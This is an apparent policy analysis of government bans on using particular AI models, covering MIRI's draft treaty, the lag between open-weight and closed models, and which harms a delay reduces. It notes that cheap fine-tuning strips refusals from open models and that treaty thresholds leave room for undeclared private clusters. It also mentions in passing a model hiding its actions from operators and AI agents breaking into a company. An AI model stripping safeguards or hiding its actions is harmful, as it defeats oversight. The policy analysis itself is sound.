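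Only the host's own government can order the machines switched off, and it may not want to, especially if the banned model comes from one of its own country's companies. This is less of a problem for a closed model like Fable. AWS has a copy in Frankfurt, but because AWS is an American company, the US government can give it orders about that copy without asking the German government.

### How MIRI's draft treaty would treat existing models

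The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is MIRI's draft treaty to stop anyone from building such a system. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. The treaty would require many mechanisms that could also help enforce a use ban, but it would leave existing models in service.

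The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations. It counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 operations. For runs between 10^22 operations and these limits, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A company could thus keep selling a model it had trained with 10^26 operations, but it could not legally train a new one with a fiftieth as many.

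Scher and colleagues would require countries to put every cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check that nobody was using it for forbidden training. They want these chips to keep running existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT. But under Article VII, the operator must switch chips off if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are being used for. That could take a permitted model offline even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

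On open weights, they accept the limit described above. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and say that it isn't feasible to stop people from using those with published weights. They would prevent only large modifications. But that limit is far too high to stop anyone from stripping out a model's refusals. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so further training on 10 million tokens, for a model that uses 32 billion of its weights at a time, takes

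6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 operations,

which is about 5,000 times below the level at which anyone has to report it.

The chip rules also leave room for private use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model from the earlier example with 280 gigabytes free. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. A criminal group with that much money could run its own copy without having to declare anything.

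These gaps matter less for the treaty's own purpose, since a small cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but they would matter a lot for a use ban. The draft's monitoring is also designed to distinguish training from inference, for example by limiting how fast chips can exchange data, and not to tell one model's inference from another's. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They write that governments would need more invasive controls if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, and that they would rather stop before that point.

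The draft would restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that do not join. According to the commentary, members could also bar non-members from renting chips remotely or using models through APIs. This would be a use ban on whole countries, meant partly to persuade them to join.

A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But that decision needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project or seize its chips, but only to prevent someone from developing or deploying superintelligence, so they could not use these measures against a host in a third country that merely served a banned coding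 model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. MIRI's Malo Bourgon argued before a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should build the capability anyway (openparliament.ca). His "off-switch" includes restrictions on the deployment and diffusion of models, which the draft treats much more lightly than training. An agreement to ban the use of particular models would need separate rules on what each data centre may serve, and a way to check compliance.

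### How soon a substitute arrives

Even if a ban stopped the use of every copy of a model, its users could switch to another. In June, Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do. If so, the order did not delay that behaviour. It could only have delayed the use of abilities that Fable or Mythos had and other models lacked.

The time gained by banning a closed model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has caught up. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.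 A similar study in October 2025 found a lag of about three months.

The four-month lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when its score is too close to the closed model's to tell them apart with confidence. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. And closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

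In July, AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models.

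CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, from 16 October, which puts the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version.

A ban can't buy the whole lag unless the government orders it on the day of release. With a lag of 120 days, an order three days after release, as with Fable, buys at most

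120 − 3 = 117 days,

while an order after 90 days buys only 30. For cyber skills, the October estimate suggests that Fable's lead lasted longer than this. GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of mid-April at the latest, so four months after Fable's launch in June, the best open model had probably not caught up with it. Averages are a poor guide to any one model, though. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open developers will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

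A rival closed model could arrive much sooner and make a ban on one named product pointless unless the government extended it to the rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped all its development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A use ban might lengthen the lag slightly by making distillation harder.

Substitutes can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Hardware is more of an obstacle at first, because many users of the best open models have to rent servers, and a government can still put pressure on the companies that rent them out. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match the frontier within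 a year.

### Which harms a delay can reduce

A four-month delay can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Suppose a hospital group has to repair 300 systems and can repair three a day. It needs 100 days, so the 117 days that a prompt ban provides are enough. With 30 days, it would repair only 90 systems before the substitute arrived.

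This argument holds only if defenders can use the time. The June order cut off access to Fable for defenders as well as attackers. Lutnick's list of 26 June fits the argument better, because it restored access to Mythos for some defenders.

A use ban on a closed model can only be effective if open models don't already have the restricted ability. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Banning a closed model would not prevent such attacks, but shipping fixes faster would help.

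Some defenders also rely on open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Each is right about a different kind of defender. A ban on open models would hurt Hugging Face, whose engineers can start using a new model overnight, but a hospital gains more from a few months with fewer attacks.

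A ban can also work well when the fault is specific to one model rather than an ability that other models share. If a model gives wrong drug doses or hides its actions from its operators, the government wants users to switch, and a good substitute makes the ban less disruptive. Similarly, moving to another host removed the objection to DeepSeek's app.

Friction is most useful against harms that many people commit casually, such as making intimate images of a classmate. If 1,000 people would misuse a model and the trouble of finding another puts off 900 of them, the number of victims might fall by about 90%. It helps much less when a single success is a catastrophe. Suppose each of the 100 who remain has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. The chance that at least one succeeds is

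1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and the people who persist are probably more capable than those who gave up.

A delay helps against biological weapons mainly if someone uses it to build defences, and four months is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Scher and colleagues say these weapons may be a case where attack stays cheap and defence remains infeasibly difficult. They think superintelligence could create other such cases, so they want a halt that could last for decades.
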